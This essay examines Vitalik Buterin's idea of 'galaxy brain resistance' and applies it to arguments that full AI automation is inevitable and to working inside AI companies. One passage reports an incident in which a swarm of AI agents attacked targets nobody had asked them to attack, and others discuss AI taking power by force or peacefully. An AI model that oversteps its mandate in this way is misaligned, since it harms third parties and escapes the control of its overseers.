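# Vitalik Buterin's "Galaxy brain resistance" and the argument that AI is inevitable

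## What galaxy brain resistance means

Galaxy brain resistance is how hard it is to misuse a style of argument to defend a conclusion that the speaker has already chosen for other reasons. The term comes from Vitalik Buterin's essay *Galaxy brain resistance*, which he published on his website on 7 November 2025. "Galaxy brain" is internet slang for reasoning so elaborate that it ends somewhere absurd. Buterin wrote the essay to make readers suspicious of several habits of argument that he sees in the AI industry, cryptocurrency and politics, and to recommend habits that are harder to misuse. He first criticizes inevitabilism, in this case the argument that AI will automate all work anyway, so people should hurry it along.

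At 19, Buterin created Ethereum, the second most valuable blockchain (a shared ledger that many computers keep synchronised without a central operator). Roberts (2023), in *Fortune*, describes how his long essays on technology have since spread his influence beyond crypto. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Buterin argued that the direction of technical progress matters as well as its speed, and that the pursuit of profit alone will not lead it in the right direction. His programme, d/acc (for defensive, decentralised or differential acceleration), is to speed up protective technologies, such as defences against disease, cyberattack and false information, in preference to others. In December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company*, he was still arguing for decentralisation, saying that AI safety should not depend on one laboratory with a decisive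 lead.

### Reasoning and rationalization

Buterin defines galaxy brain resistance by asking "how difficult is it to abuse" a style of thinking to argue for whatever one wants. Resistance is a matter of degree, and because he gives no scale, assessing it takes some judgment. He begins with two arguments that have very low resistance.

One example is a sales pitch for a crypto token, with blanks for the industry, the customers and the sums of money. The pitch is that a new decentralised marketplace will transform the industry, that the token gives its holders a say in running it, and that the token will be worth billions if the project captures even 1% of the market. The blanks make it clear that the argument doesn't depend on the product. The same pitch would work for taxi rides or dentistry. Dentacoin, a real token marketed as the blockchain solution for the world's dental industry, once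 had a market value of more than $1.8 billion. Nothing in the pitch helps a buyer judge whether the project will capture even that modest-sounding 1%.

The other argument is political and much worse. A speaker blames an ethnic minority for disorder and for draining the country's resources, and proposes to remove all of them permanently. The speaker admits this would be a grim act, but says it would happen only once. The speaker argues that if the economy then grew even half a percentage point faster, the country would be twelve times richer in 500 years than otherwise.

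The arithmetic is correct. An extra 0.5% a year for 500 years multiplies income by 1.005^500, or about 12.1. (If growth rises from 2% to 2.5% a year, the factor is about 11.5.) But if expelling part of the workforce lowers growth by half a point instead, after 500 years the country is about a twelfth as rich as it would have been. If the boost is real but fades after 50 years, the gain is 28%. Compounding turns a small guess about growth into an enormous number, and the speaker has no evidence for the guess. Even if the boost were proven, the argument would still depend on the premise that a state may destroy people's lives in exchange for other people's future income, which no growth rate supports.

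Buterin describes this kind of analysis as treating the argument as a mathematical object in a philosophy class. He thinks it more realistic to notice that in the real world such arguments are "almost always not reasoning" but rationalization. The speaker already hates the group, or holds a lot of the token, and looks for arguments afterwards. Those arguments help the speaker overcome their own better judgment, and they recruit clever people whom open greed or hatred would have put off. "Almost always" is an empirical claim, and Buterin supports it with examples but no count, though few readers will dispute it for the two arguments above.

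### What the idea is not

Buterin compares galaxy brain resistance to the demand that scientific theories be falsifiable, writing that arguments able to justify any conclusion "imply nothing". The two are only loosely similar. A theory is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. The token pitch is easily falsifiable, since one can wait a few years and check the project's market share, but buyers have to decide before then. Conversely, no observation could refute a moral rule such as "never kill an innocent person", yet the rule is hard to use to justify whatever one wants.

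Readers also equate the idea with the complaint that an argument "proves too much". A short notice recommending the essay to a discussion forum, *[Linkpost] Galaxy brain resistance*, describes its subject in those words. In Slate Star Codex's *Proving Too Much* (2013), the blogger Scott Alexander gives the example of the argument that you can't be an atheist because nobody can disprove God, which would also mean that you can't disbelieve in Bigfoot. The philosopher Moti Mizrahi, in *On Proving Too Much*, shows that people who make this complaint may mean different things by it. All of them produce a parallel argument with a false or implausible conclusion, as Gaunilo did when he answered Anselm's proof of God, the greatest conceivable being, with a matching proof of a perfect island. A critic may then infer that one of Anselm's premises is false, that the form of the argument is invalid,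 or only that the premises give inconclusive support.

Low galaxy brain resistance is closest to that last, mildest verdict, except that it applies to a whole family of arguments. The arguments for ethnic removal and for building a road both follow the pattern "accept a cost now for a much larger benefit later." A bigot's use of the pattern doesn't make the road a bad idea, but the pattern alone is very weak support for building it. Someone who wants the road also needs specific evidence, such as traffic counts.

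Galaxy brain resistance also differs from motivated reasoning, in which a person's wishes steer their search for evidence. Resistance is a property of a style of argument, whoever uses it. Honest people often use low-resistance styles, while even a very biased accountant has little room to distort the result when adding up a column of figures in public, because that style has high resistance.

### Longtermism, bans and crypto finance

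Longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions, shows how a style of argument can be both important and easy to abuse. Buterin quotes 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation in the effective altruism movement, which calculates that 8 billion people per century for 500 million years comes to forty quadrillion people. Almost any present sacrifice looks trivial next to that number. He still defends long-term thinking, pointing out that without it nobody would build roads, and Ethereum's users would permanently damage its credibility by rewriting the ledger whenever a hacker stole money.

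Buterin complains that because the long term is far away, people can tell beautiful stories about where any action will lead. In markets, for example, a dollar due in thirty years is worth about 6 cents today at an interest rate of 10%, but 74 cents at 1%. Low rates make distant promises more valuable, and Buterin associates them with unrealistic narratives, followed by a bubble and then a crash. His political example is "bridges to nowhere", projects whose promised long-term value never arrives.

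Buterin instead proposes judging an action taken for the sake of the long term by whether similar actions have delivered long-term benefits before. Economic growth does well by this standard, and Buterin, following the economist Tyler Cowen, counts it among the very few things that reliably compound. But the ethnic-removal argument also appeals to growth, so the standard works only if one judges the record of the means (expelling a people) rather than that of the goal. It also helps little in unprecedented situations, where no new idea, good or bad, has a track record.

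Bans raise a similar problem. Someone who merely finds a practice distasteful can nearly always call it a threat to public morals or social cohesion, and no opponent can prove that it isn't. Buterin would ask for a clear story of harm to identifiable victims, which is much harder to invent because other people can check whether the victims exist. Read strictly, this standard would leave some real harms alone. Traffic fumes certainly make people ill, for example, but nobody can name the person whom one particular car's exhaust made ill.

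In finance, Buterin applies the test to his own industry. A common defence of highly speculative crypto assets is that gambling on them offers ordinary people a way up the class ladder. Suppose each doubling or halving of wealth is one step on that ladder, and someone with $200,000 bets $100,000 on a fair coin. Winning leaves $300,000, a rise of log₂(1.5), or 0.58 of a step. Losing leaves $100,000, a fall of one full step. The bet is fair in dollars but moves the gambler down about 0.2 of a step on average. The gambler would need to win about 63% of the time to break even on the ladder.

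The result of the coin-flip example depends on the curve used to describe how much each extra dollar matters. In 1948 the economist Milton Friedman and the statistician Leonard Savage suggested that each extra dollar might matter more when it helps lift a person from one class into the next. Somebody just below such a threshold could reasonably take the bet. A defender of speculation can therefore answer the example by choosing a different curve, which is a decent reason to want a standard that doesn't require anyone to agree on one.

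Buterin suggests "low-risk" as a term with galaxy brain resistance. In *Low-risk defi can be for Ethereum what search was for Google* (2025), published seven weeks before the galaxy brain essay, he urged Ethereum's community to build its economy on low-risk "defi", or decentralised finance, meaning financial services that run as software on a blockchain. He listed payments, savings, synthetic assets, fully collateralised lending and exchange between these, and used deposit rates on Aave, a lending platform, as an illustration. "Low-risk" is harder to misuse than "good" because the promoters of any token believe, or will say, that it is good for the world, but they can't as easily call a token low-risk when its buyers keep losing their savings.

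A run on Aave in April 2026 soon tested the "low-risk" label. After an exploit, depositors rushed to leave whether or not their own pools had any exposure, until borrowers had taken up all the available funds. The digital-asset firm NYDIG reported estimates of the bad debt between $123 million and $230 million, more than Aave's insurance mechanisms could cover. Christopher, in *Is DeFi Safe Anymore?*, quotes Manuel Aráoz, a co-founder of the security company OpenZeppelin, who in 2026 declared all of defi unsafe, including "low-risk" names such as Aave, because he said AI coding agents had become superhuman at finding vulnerabilities. This counts against Buterin's judgment of September 2025 that a core of defi was "proving remarkably robust", but it supports his choice of label, since critics could point to losses and say that the label was wrong. A determined defender could still dismiss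 the April run as a rare event.

Prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the prices serve as probability estimates, are a harder case for Buterin because he has money in them. His defence is that the idea had supporters for decades before anyone could profit from it, so profit can't have produced the argument. This is a good test of where an idea came from, but it only rules out motives that arrived later, and an academic can become attached to a clever mechanism without earning anything from it. It also doesn't justify the businesses that now call themselves prediction markets. Buterin seems to agree. The Block's *Polymarket investor Vitalik Buterin says prediction markets need to stop catering to 'dumb opinions'* (2026) reports his worry that the platforms were drifting towards sports betting and short-term bets on crypto prices, which have no "societal information value".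 He had taken part in a $45 million funding round for Polymarket, one of the largest prediction markets, so he was arguing against his own financial interest.

### Motives and truth

A person can believe a true thing for a bad reason, so rejecting a conclusion because of where it came from is a mistake in logic. The token may go up even if its seller is greedy, and a company that profits from automation may be right that automation is coming. Buterin's diagnosis of rationalization therefore does not refute a conclusion by itself.

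The diagnosis is also easy to abuse. In Slate Star Codex's *Caution On Bias Arguments* (2019), Alexander points out that people can find a bias behind either side of any question. People might support moon colonies because of science fiction or defence-industry lobbying, and might oppose them because they dislike technology or are impatient with distant payoffs. He adds that people notice the biases that run against their own side and overlook the rest. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, tells a story on the site Read the Sequences about warning an acquaintance that clever people are good at arguing themselves into error. The next time Yudkowsky said something unwelcome, the man sighed and called him a sophisticated arguer, without identifying any flaw in the argument. Yudkowsky calls this a "Fully General Counterargument", meaning an objection that can be used against any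 argument. "You are rationalizing" can be used the same way, so it has about as little galaxy brain resistance as anything in Buterin's essay.

One could accuse Buterin himself of arguing from self-interest. He co-founded Ethereum, and he openly says that he recommends low-risk defi partly because it supports the value of ETH, Ethereum's currency. But a reader who suspects him of promoting his own asset can still check whether the recommended products lose people's money, and the answer doesn't depend on who proposed them. The objection therefore weakens the standards he offers much less than it weakens his remarks about motive.

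Listeners can also learn from how an argument reached them. *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, an essay on selective reporting, describes a coin that lands heads 99% of the time. In 10,000 flips it will still land tails about 100 times, and a reporter who mentions only those can make the coin look biased towards tails without lying. False theories likewise have some valid arguments for them, so listeners need to know how hard it was to come up with the one they are hearing.

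A persuasive argument is weaker evidence when its style works almost as well for false claims as for true ones. Suppose a listener gives a claim a 20% chance of being true. In a demanding style of argument, an advocate might manage a persuasive case 90% of the time when the claim is true and 30% of the time when it is false. Hearing such a case should move the listener from 20% to about 43%. In an easy style, the figures might be 90% and 85%, and the listener should move only to about 21%. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured them for any real style. The estimate doesn't drop below 20% in either case, which answers the complaint about motives. Learning that an argument was easy to make is a reason to ignore it, not to believe the opposite.

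The test works best when people apply it to themselves before a dispute begins. Alexander thinks people are more honest about their own biases than about other people's, and can do something about their own, such as reading the best case for the other side. He would allow accusing an opponent of bias in a few situations, for instance when the accusation reveals surprising information or when a less biased source is available. He has in mind cases like a drug company funding the study that praises its drug. In all other cases, the premises still need an answer, and Buterin answers those of inevitabilism as well as pointing to the motive behind it.

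## The argument that full automation is inevitable, and Buterin's objections

Buterin's main example of inevitabilism comes from Mechanize, a startup whose stated aim is to fully automate the economy, with AI and robots doing virtually all the work that humans now do for pay. He attacks a tweet by the company, whose founders had made a much fuller case on 6 October 2025, a month before his essay. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) compares humanity to a stream running down into a valley, where any barriers people put up only delay the water.

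### Mechanize's case

Barnett and colleagues begin by arguing that each invention depends on earlier ones (nobody could build a telescope before somebody could grind lenses), and that once the prerequisites exist, the invention tends to follow quickly, often from several people at once. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

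Societies with no contact also converge. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs' civilization had developed separately from Europe's for over 10,000 years, yet both had irrigated farming, street grids around central plazas, currency and bureaucracies that collected taxes. The founders conclude that a problem often has only one efficient solution, which any society facing it will eventually find.

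This is good evidence that removing one inventor rarely prevents an invention, but much weaker evidence about timing. The Aztecs had no steel, gunpowder or ocean-going ships when the Spanish arrived with all three, so two societies on the same path can be many centuries apart. Nobody was trying to stop Hall or Bell either, so their cases don't show whether a deliberate effort to stop an invention can work.

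Barnett and colleagues therefore also need to show that deliberate attempts to stop a technology fail, and they address two apparent counterexamples. They argue that the United States could nearly give up on nuclear power because coal, gas and hydroelectricity do the same job at a similar price. Nuclear weapons have no such substitute, and many countries built and kept them despite international efforts to limit their spread. They concede that human cloning looks like a real exception, but argue that it would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage and that only about one generation has passed since it became feasible. They expect bans to fail when a technology offers quick and overwhelming advantages. Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery didn't stop smugglers from taking the designs abroad, and American restrictions on strong encryption collapsed within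 five years in the 1990s.

They think full automation offers this kind of advantage. A vacuum helps a person clean faster, but every room still needs a person, whereas a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with no people. The founders apply this to virtually every job. They expect tools that assist workers to do well while AI remains limited, but think that in the long run the companies and countries that insist on keeping people in the work will lose to those that don't.

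Buterin links to *Technocalvinism*, a reply by Luke Drago that he reviewed in draft. Drago's company, Workshop Labs, builds AI meant to keep people economically useful. Drago names the founders' position after John Calvin's doctrine that God settles each person's fate before birth. He points out that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but never used them for transport. The usual explanation is that they lacked suitable animals. Drago answers that people could have pushed wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded cargo onto the animals' backs. So a society can know about a useful technology and leave it unused for centuries. But the Aztecs had no rivals with carts, while AI companies watch one another's products constantly, so their situation is much closer to the competition the founders describe.

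Drago's complaint about the exceptions is stronger. The founders start with a claim about technologies in general, then narrow it to those with a decisive advantage. He thinks this makes their position unfalsifiable, because they can say that any technology people gave up had no decisive advantage. This is slightly unfair, since one can judge in advance whether a technology has substitutes and how quickly it brings benefits. But the founders set no date by which the outcome must arrive, so they can count even a fifty-year ban as a delay.

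### From "it will happen" to "hurry it along"

Someone who calls full automation inevitable may mean that it will happen eventually, that stopping their own work on it would change nothing, or that people should hasten it. None of these follows from the others. Buterin grants that eventual automation is perhaps a reasonable prediction, but objects that the tweet goes straight from that prediction to the conclusion that people should hasten it. In a discussion started by the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit on the forum LessWrong, one commenter compared the mistake to arguing that because a moving car will eventually stop, it makes no difference whether the driver brakes or hits a wall.

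The founders argue in a separate section of their essay that full automation is desirable, so they don't make this jump. They expect material abundance, cures that extend billions of lives, much faster invention and perhaps an end to chronic pain. Buterin's charge therefore doesn't refute the company's full case. But the section is very short, and the founders assert that the benefits will likely far outweigh the drawbacks without examining the drawbacks.

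Drago takes one of those costs from Barnett, who guessed earlier in 2025 that there was a one in three chance of wages crashing below subsistence level within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. In the discussion with Kulveit, Barnett answers that automation will create enough wealth for people to live on welfare, charity, family support, investments and the few jobs where customers prefer a human. That could work, but it requires governments to stay generous towards people whose labour they no longer need. Drago observes that many oil-rich states, which are in a similar position, have treated their citizens badly.

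Most of these benefits are reasons to want automation eventually, but the medical cures are also a reason to hurry. About 60 million people die each year. If full automation would prevent all of those deaths, which is a very generous assumption, a year's delay would result in 60 million preventable deaths, or 0.75% of the roughly 8 billion people alive. Counting only people alive today, the delay would still be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 0.75 percentage points.

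Barnett thinks a pause would not meaningfully lower the risk of AI taking power by force. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that even an extra year or two spent on making AI safe could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Whether hastening automation is good depends far more on which of them is right than on the history of aluminium.

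The founders can't consistently claim that stopping their own work would change nothing, because they finish by advertising for software engineers who want to "help accelerate the inevitable". Drago compares this to Marx, who called revolution a law of history and also wrote a pamphlet to start one. He says that people who truly believe their cause is inevitable don't need to do anything for it. That goes too far, since it can be worth hastening something inevitable, as when a doctor treats an infection that would clear up by itself. But if new engineers bring full automation forward, engineers who turn down the job delay it.

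### How much one company matters

Buterin objects that inevitabilism assumes an almost perfectly liquid market, in which somebody else immediately takes the place of anyone who leaves. He thinks AI is the opposite, because a very small number of people and companies make much of the progress. Drago cites the pay offered to researchers as evidence. Meta offered one researcher a billion dollars and, when the researcher refused, reportedly added another half billion.

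The size of the effect depends on replaceability, the extent to which others would do the same work if one person or company stopped. In an invented example, a firm supplies 20% of the pace on a path to full automation that would take ten years if the firm kept operating. If the firm closes and rivals replace three quarters of its contribution, the pace falls by 5% and the path takes 10 / 0.95 years, about half a year longer. If nobody replaces any of it, the path takes 10 / 0.8 years, or 2.5 years longer. In general, when a firm supplies a share *s* of the pace and others replace a fraction *r* of that share after it closes, a path of *T* years becomes *T* / (1 − *s*(1 − *r*)) years.

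By the same formula, the objection is much weaker against Mechanize than against the largest AI companies. If a startup accounted for 0.5% of the pace and nobody replaced it, closing it would lengthen the ten-year path by about 18 days.

Defenders of inevitabilism can reply that if one company held back, others would largely take its place. Its investors and staff would move to a competitor, and Chinese developers might carry on regardless. Amodei accepts a version of this argument. In a passage quoted in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), he warns that if American companies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will pull ahead.

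However, the lead depends partly on what the leader does. Followers can read a leader's published methods or train their models on its outputs, a technique called distillation, so a slower leader would leave them with less to copy. The more they depend on copying, the less of the leader's work they can replace. Amodei concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that being ahead "also accelerates the field". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes more bluntly in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's racing induces others to race. If they are right, a leading company's exit could slow progress by more than the company's own contribution. For example, if the 20% firm closed and its rivals, under less pressure, eased off by another 5% of the original pace, the ten-year path would become more than three years longer.

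Drago also argues from the history of AI. OpenAI began as a nonprofit with a billion dollars from donors who expected no return, and later released ChatGPT although most people inside the company doubted it would succeed. He thinks such choices brought general AI decades closer. The founders' observation about GPT-4 suggests instead that the supply of chips determined the timing. But they observed the two-year gap between sufficient computing power and GPT-4 in a world where OpenAI existed, and nobody knows how long the gap would have been without OpenAI.

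AI research talent may not stay scarce. Fortune (2026) reported in June Anthropic's warning that AI systems could begin to design and train their own successors (recursive self-improvement) sooner than most institutions were prepared for. The more research AI does, the less a researcher's departure slows progress, so Buterin's point about the few people who matter is probably strongest now.

### Whether restraint spreads

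Buterin also objects that people make decisions collectively. One company's refusal can set an example, and it can make later action easier even if nobody follows immediately. Events in 2026 give this some support.

In July, 1,171 employees of companies that develop the most capable AI models signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that competition puts every company and country under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing down together. Amodei's essay followed on 12 September. Two things had changed his mind. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. In addition, in an incident involving OpenAI, a swarm of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack.

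He proposed that each company give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, and committed Anthropic to this without waiting for the others. He also called for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and for governments to seek agreements with authoritarian states. He said that pacing did not mean halting.

Within nine hours, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Sam Altman of OpenAI had agreed with him, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed the direction but said the details needed work. Altman also said OpenAI would bring in outside evaluators, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

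David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, argued that slowing down would let adversaries catch up. He dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down voluntarily, and said that if they didn't, the proposal was a bid for favourable regulation or an election-season trick. Goertzel (2026) recounts in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* that the White House also pushed back and that Beijing denounced the essay as fearmongering.

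Endorsing a slowdown is easy, but on 30 November Anthropic took a step by itself. In June, it had supported a pause only if several leading laboratories in several countries stopped under the same conditions. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, until at least January. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) gives the delay as at least six weeks. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

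So at least one company has slowed down, though not by much. Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog who slows from 90 km/h to 85. For the sake of argument, he assumes that six more generations of Anthropic's models lie between the start of runaway self-improvement and its outcome. Six waits of 14 days would total 12 weeks at most. Waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, about the extra time that Amodei said could greatly reduce the risk.

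InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026) reports that OpenAI proposed two safety principles for the whole industry within hours of Anthropic's announcement. That fits Buterin's idea that restraint sets an example, but a company gives up less by proposing principles than by delaying training, so a rival postponing its own training would be much better evidence. Investors didn't punish Anthropic, whose shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, according to Parekh, although one morning's price is weak evidence.

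A more basic reply to Buterin is that humanity will learn to coordinate too late. Kulveit argues that the founders ignore the possibility that civilization could get better at choosing which technologies to develop. A critic in the same discussion answered that this would take 100 to 500 years, while the problem with AI will arrive in 10 to 50. The agreement of September 2026 shows that rivals can change their public positions in a day, but not that they can enforce a speed limit on one another, let alone on China.

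### Building something else

Finally, Buterin objects that inevitabilism leaves out options. Besides continuing or shutting down, Mechanize could switch to partial automation, which keeps people involved in the work. This would prolong the period in which humans and AI together outperform AI alone, giving society more time to prepare for superintelligence.

Drago bases this on renewable energy. Governments and investors supported it while it was uncompetitive, and as producers made more of it, the cost fell until it could compete with fossil fuels. He hopes AI that assists people will follow the same learning curve, and credits Buterin with suggesting the argument. His proposals include AI systems that each work for one person and draw on that person's knowledge, cheap models that small groups can run themselves, and superhuman tools for narrow problems, like AlphaFold, which predicts protein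 shapes.

The founders' example of the cleaning robot is still a good reply. Solar panels and coal plants produce the same electricity, so buyers had no reason to stay with coal once solar was cheap. But a worker with an AI assistant still needs wages. If AI alone can do the job equally well, the customer pays extra for the human, however cheap the AI becomes. Drago partly concedes this, accepting that assistive AI may not stay competitive at every task. He also warns that assistive AI could become too expensive compared with the alternatives if too many people lose their jobs first.

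He also relied on the weakness of AI agents in 2025, when they were "stumbling" at best. By September 2026, Amodei was attributing the whole field's acceleration mainly to AI's contribution. Partial automation now looks more like a way to gain time than a permanent alternative. Buterin mostly recommends it for that purpose, so the reply weakens his case less than Drago's.

### Money, power and earlier beliefs

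Buterin doesn't expect any of these objections to defeat inevitabilism, because he thinks it is mostly rationalization, often by people pursuing money or political power. He says Mechanize's motive is clear, since its entire business is hastening automation. He adds that you have the most leverage when people have the strongest incentive to make you give up opposing them. This is useful advice for the engineers Mechanize wants to hire, since companies usually need the people they advertise for.

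Kulveit reached a similar verdict, calling the founders' essay an example of smart people inventing justifications for doing evil. A commenter replied that the founders seemed to have held similar views well before they started Mechanize, so a wish to justify their work there couldn't explain those views. Buterin defends prediction markets in the same way. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, defends AI leaders' warnings this way too, noting that Amodei was already discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, before he worked in the industry. Anyone who accepts this defence for Buterin or Amodei should accept it for Mechanize's founders, if they did hold those views before starting the company.

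Kulveit answered that Barnett's views, at least, had shifted. In a comment about two years earlier, Barnett had said it was somewhat likely that humans would gradually cede power to AI and that AI would eventually stop following their wishes, an outcome that "would also be very bad". Barnett replied that his views had changed, but less than Kulveit inferred. His moral objection was mainly to AI taking power by force, and he had written in 2023 that a peaceful AI takeover would be good. He said he wanted to accelerate AI because medical breakthroughs could save billions of lives.

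This exchange counts against the simplest version of Buterin's diagnosis, since Barnett seems to have approved of a peaceful handover to AI before Mechanize existed. The founders' confidence that nobody can steer technology is less evident in his earlier writing. In the comment that Kulveit quoted, Barnett still hoped that people could use AI to foresee the bad outcome and reduce the harm. If the business shaped his beliefs, it more likely shaped his belief in inevitability, which is also the most useful one for recruiting. But this is a guess based on a few comments by one of three founders.

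## Gaining power for good ends and reforming AI companies from within

Someone who rejects inevitabilism can still find reasons to join the AI industry. They may want to gain as much money and influence as possible now, to do good with them at a decisive later moment (power maximization). Or they may join a company they think is harmful in order to improve it (working from within). Buterin thinks both arguments have very low galaxy brain resistance. In November 2026, he and Scott Alexander publicly disagreed about whether AI company staff who fear their own work should quit.

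### Why good intentions are hard to see

Buterin objects that when people say they are seeking power for good ends, observers can't tell from the stated aim whether they mean it until they have won, when it may be too late to do anything about it. Suppose two people each start an AI company, one to make powerful AI benefit everyone and the other to rule the world. Both need to raise money, hire the best researchers, befriend officials and stay ahead of their rivals. Both will say they are doing it for humanity, because that helps with recruiting. They start to act differently only after one of them has won, when the altruist shares the power and the egoist keeps it.

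Suppose an observer thinks one founder in five is sincere. If every founder promises to share, the promise leaves that estimate at 20%. But if 60% of sincere founders and only 10% of the others would give an outside body the power to stop them, seeing a founder do this should raise the estimate to 60%. These numbers are invented, but the example suggests that Buterin's objection has a limit, because an altruist doesn't have to imitate the egoist in everything, and it is fair to be suspicious of one who does.

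Alexander also defends AI leaders' warnings by pointing to what they said before they had anything to gain, which is better evidence than what they say now. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. This evidence is a good answer to people who think the companies invented the danger. But it doesn't show what the leaders would do after winning, because a person can sincerely fear AI and also want to be the one who controls it.

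Founders may feel that they can skip all this because they know their own intentions. They are taking the inside view, which means judging a case by its own details rather than by how similar cases have usually turned out (the outside view). The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once worked with a team writing a school textbook, whose members guessed that they would need about two years. One of them then recalled that about 40% of comparable teams had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years, and Kahneman's team ended up taking eight.

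A founder who means well can be trusted with power on the inside view, but the outside view is much less flattering, because nearly everyone who has gathered power thought this about themselves, including the people who went on to abuse it. The outside view does leave a founder some room to choose the answer by choosing the comparison. Rich people who promised to give their money away are a more encouraging comparison than revolutionaries who promised to hand power to the people, so a founder will naturally prefer it. Still, critics can dispute a comparison that the founder has to name, which they can't do with a private feeling of good faith.

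### Wealth that grows while commitment fades

Sincere people also change, which Buterin illustrates with someone who invests now to do good later. Their wealth grows by about 7% a year, while their commitment to the cause fades by about 10% a year, which he calls value drift. After ten years, their wealth has nearly doubled (1.07^10 ≈ 1.97), but their commitment has fallen to about 35% of what it was (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35). Multiplying the two gives about 0.69, so the cause gets about 31% less than if the person had given everything at the start.

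The multiplication makes most sense for a group. If a tenth of the remaining donors lose interest completely each year, about 35 out of 100 are left after ten years. Each has 1.97 times the original money, so together they can give about 69% of what the whole group could have given at the start. The multiplication is a simplification for a single person, because someone who cares half as much doesn't necessarily give half as much.

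The drift figure is also rough, and the conclusion depends on it. With 7% growth, waiting is worthwhile if commitment fades by less than about 6.5% a year. With 10% drift, waiting is worthwhile if wealth grows by more than about 11% a year, and early shares in a successful AI company can grow much faster than that. The example shows that drift can outweigh growth, but a reader with different figures may reasonably reach the opposite conclusion.

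Donors can also commit their money in advance. Chuck Feeney, a co-founder of the retailer Duty Free Shoppers, transferred his stake to a foundation in 1984, while the business was still growing, and his foundations eventually gave away about $8 billion. A donor who does this still gets the growth, with far less risk of drift, but cannot change course if the cause turns out to be a poor one.

Doing this with influence is much harder. Whether a chief executive slows a company down at the decisive moment depends on what the chief executive wants then, and on what the board, investors and staff will accept. The value-drift argument is therefore weaker for saving money, the case Buterin used, than for an AI leader who promises to be responsible later.

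Friends might notice the drift before the person does, but only if they have kept some distance themselves. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the effective altruism movement has become too entangled with the AI industry to oppose it, and is too willing to let AI take charge of the future. If he is right, a worried employee can't rely on the movement for an independent opinion.

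### Working from within

Buterin describes trying to reform AI companies from within as a mix of power maximization and inevitabilism. It rests on two assumptions that are convenient for someone with an interesting and very well-paid job. The first is that employees must gain seniority and trust before they can change anything, so in the meantime they do what any ambitious colleague would do. The second is that the company will carry on regardless, so helping it does little extra harm.

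There is still a good case for staying. Employees can study the most capable models before outsiders can, and some safety research requires that early access. They can also influence decisions about training and release. The July letter asking for ways to slow down together carried weight because its signatories worked for the companies involved. If a careful person resigns, the company may replace them with someone less careful.

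An employee who makes this last argument can't claim both that anybody could do the job and that staying makes a great difference. The argument works for people whose replacements would be equally good engineers but would care less about safety, provided that caring affects what the company does. It applies to a safety researcher who can delay a release, but probably not to an engineer who makes training runs faster, however worried that engineer may be.

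Buterin's example of working from within is Russia's economic technocrats. Herman Gref was Vladimir Putin's economy minister from 2000 to 2007 and then took over Sberbank, the country's largest bank. Elvira Nabiullina succeeded him at the ministry and became head of the central bank in 2013. Both had reputations as capable, market-minded reformers. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze much of Russia's reserves. Nabiullina's central bank responded by more than doubling its interest rate, to 20%, and restricting the movement of money abroad. These measures helped prevent a financial collapse, and so helped the state keep paying for the war.

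The example shows that skilled insiders serve whatever goals their superiors choose, regardless of what the insiders hoped for when they joined. It is less useful for deciding whether Gref and Nabiullina should have resigned, because nobody knows who would have replaced them or how well Russia would have coped. Oil and gas exports also did a lot to keep the economy going. The example is also only one case. Mikhail Gorbachev, by contrast, rose through the Soviet Communist Party and then dismantled much of its power, although he could do so only because he had reached the very top.

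The Russian example applies much better to people who make AI more capable than to people who make it safer. A less competent central banker would have left Russia with less money for the war, so opponents of the war had reason to want a competent one to leave. But replacing a safety researcher with a less competent one might leave the world with a more dangerous model. Safety work and capabilities work do overlap, since a model that behaves reliably is also easier to sell.

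### What SURA asks

The proposal's best-known name, SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"), comes from an opponent, Alexander, who coined it in the LessWrong post *Against SURA*. *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his definition. Under this definition, AI companies that take the danger seriously must stop even if they expect the others to keep racing. Employees who take it seriously should quit even if they work on safety, and even if their company is better than its competitors. Countries that take it seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if others, such as China, carry on. Alexander adds that SURA has "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway".

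Buterin uses the name more narrowly, for the idea that employees who believe their company is recklessly building something that could end the world should leave and tell the media and governments why. The difference matters because one engineer can resign without the company closing, so a good argument against closing the company may be a poor argument against resigning.

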